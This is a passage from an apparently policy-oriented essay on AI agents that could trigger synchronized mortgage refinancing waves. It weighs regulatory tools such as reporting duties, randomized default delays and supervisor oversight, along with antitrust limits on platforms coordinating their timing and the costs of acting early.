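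International bodies are at a similar stage. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial authorities, opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI on June 10, 2026. A week later, G7 leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the risks of advanced AI further. In March 2025, IOSCO, the international organization of securities regulators, published a consultation report on AI in capital markets that covered dependence on a few technology suppliers. None of these bodies can impose rules directly on companies.

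In the United States, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned in February 2025 that widespread use of generative AI could lead to herding. In June 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission withdrew a proposed rule on brokers and advisers that use predictive technology. The rule would have addressed conflicts of interest between firms and their clients, but it would not have prohibited many agents from selling at the same moment if each was acting in its client's interest.

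Binding rules already cover parts of the problem. European investment firms that trade by algorithm must test their programs and be able to shut them off. American brokers must block orders that exceed preset limits. Both rules apply to each firm separately. Since January 2025, European and British law has also let financial supervisors oversee technology suppliers that they or the government designate as critical. These powers mainly concern outages and cyberattacks. They could help if a widely used model failed, but they don't limit how many agents that are functioning properly can act on the same trigger.

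### Who could be responsible

Controls get harder to apply as agents deal with more outsiders. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents that one organization runs, agents that several organizations run under shared rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no common authority. An agent that requests quotes from thirty lenders is close to the last case. Each company in the chain controls only part of the combined result.

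The model provider is best placed to prevent shared errors. It can correct bad refinancing advice for every client at once and release an update to a few clients first, so that a new fault doesn't reach everyone on the same day. But it may not know what loans its clients have or when another company's app triggers the model.

The agent platform, the company whose app the client uses, often has more control than the model's supplier over whether agents act in lockstep. It sets the default thresholds, chooses which lenders appear first and decides when agents check rates. It can vary these settings and report its clients' combined activity. Sometimes the same company supplies both the model and the platform.

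Lenders can see applications arriving and can charge more for faster processing. A lender with a long queue could offer a discount to borrowers who accept a later date, and agents acting in their clients' interest would then spread out. This would shorten the queue but would not ease the hedging problem.

Only a market supervisor could combine information from all of these companies with data on hedgers. It would need legal power to collect that information, including from technology companies it doesn't usually oversee. A reasonable division of responsibility would assign shared faults to providers, triggers and reporting to platforms, and the combined risk across the market to the supervisor.

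Liability after the event would work poorly for a wave of refinancing. A court can hold a company responsible when its agent makes an unauthorized payment, but in a refinancing wave no agent does anything wrong. Each does what its client wants and adds perhaps a millionth of the harm. A duty that applies beforehand, such as reporting or varying default settings, does not depend on finding a wrongful act.

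#### Agents that are not regulated advisers

American law on investment advisers covers paid advice about securities, and an ordinary home loan is not a security. Separate laws require a license for people who take mortgage applications or negotiate terms for pay. These laws clearly cover a human loan officer, but it is less clear how they apply to a general assistant that fills in forms for a monthly subscription and receives nothing from the lender. They may not cover an assistant that only compares offers.

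Breeden's list of issues for regulators includes how users give consent to an agent and who is liable when it makes a wrong payment. The British Treasury plans to consult on how payment rules should apply to agents.

Closing this gap would protect clients from bad or disloyal advice, but it wouldn't prevent lockstep. A licensed adviser has to serve the client, so it would normally recommend refinancing on the same day as an unlicensed one.

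#### Why platforms can't simply agree to take turns

Platforms could avoid a rush by each agreeing to submit its clients' applications in a different week, but competition law makes this risky. Platforms compete partly on speed, so agreeing not to offer immediate applications means agreeing not to compete on quality. A shared timetable could also help them coordinate on fees.

A good purpose may not excuse an agreement to limit competition. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that competitors could not justify such a ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. It might also reject an argument from platforms that fast service endangers the bond market. European law is more open to agreements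 that benefit consumers, but the platforms would have to show that the restriction was necessary and that consumers received a fair share of the gains.

Each platform can randomize its clients' timing without consulting its rivals, although it might lose customers. A government can also require every platform to add a random delay, as Britain does for electric car chargers. Platforms could send their data only to the supervisor, so that competitors never see one another's plans.

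### The case for waiting

Households already lose money by being slow to refinance, while the harm from AI agents in the mortgage market is still a forecast. The median household that Keys and colleagues judged to have missed a chance to refinance was losing $160 a month. In the earlier illustration with the strongest hedging loop, agents added 11 basis points to a move in rates, which would cost someone taking out a $300,000 loan at 6.5 percent about $22 a month. With the weakest loop, which is closer to present conditions, the extra cost is about $2. When rates are falling, the loop makes new loans cheaper. A rule that kept households slow to refinance in order to steady the bond market could therefore cost them much more than it saved.

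These averages leave out the risk that a large hedger fails and damages other institutions. That risk is a reason to watch hedgers' capital closely, but slowing down households may not be the best way to reduce it.

Early rules could also address the wrong problem. For example, a law could require many competing providers, but in Kohli's simulation this did not reduce worst-case selling. Detailed rules might also favor large technology companies that can afford to comply, leaving more households dependent on the same few agents.

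But some measures are much easier to adopt early. Britain required random delays for new chargers before most drivers had an electric car, so manufacturers could build them in from the start. Default settings for financial agents are also easier to choose early, because clients tend to keep them and companies will resist changing them once clients expect instant service.

The measures also differ in what they cost households and how easily a government could reverse them. A new type of mortgage can last thirty years, and a mandatory delay costs clients money every time they refinance. Reporting and population tests cost households almost nothing, and supervisors can drop them if they find no problem. With mortgage rates above 7 percent, few borrowers can gain by refinancing, so supervisors have some time to collect this information before a fall in rates gives millions of agents a reason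 to refinance.
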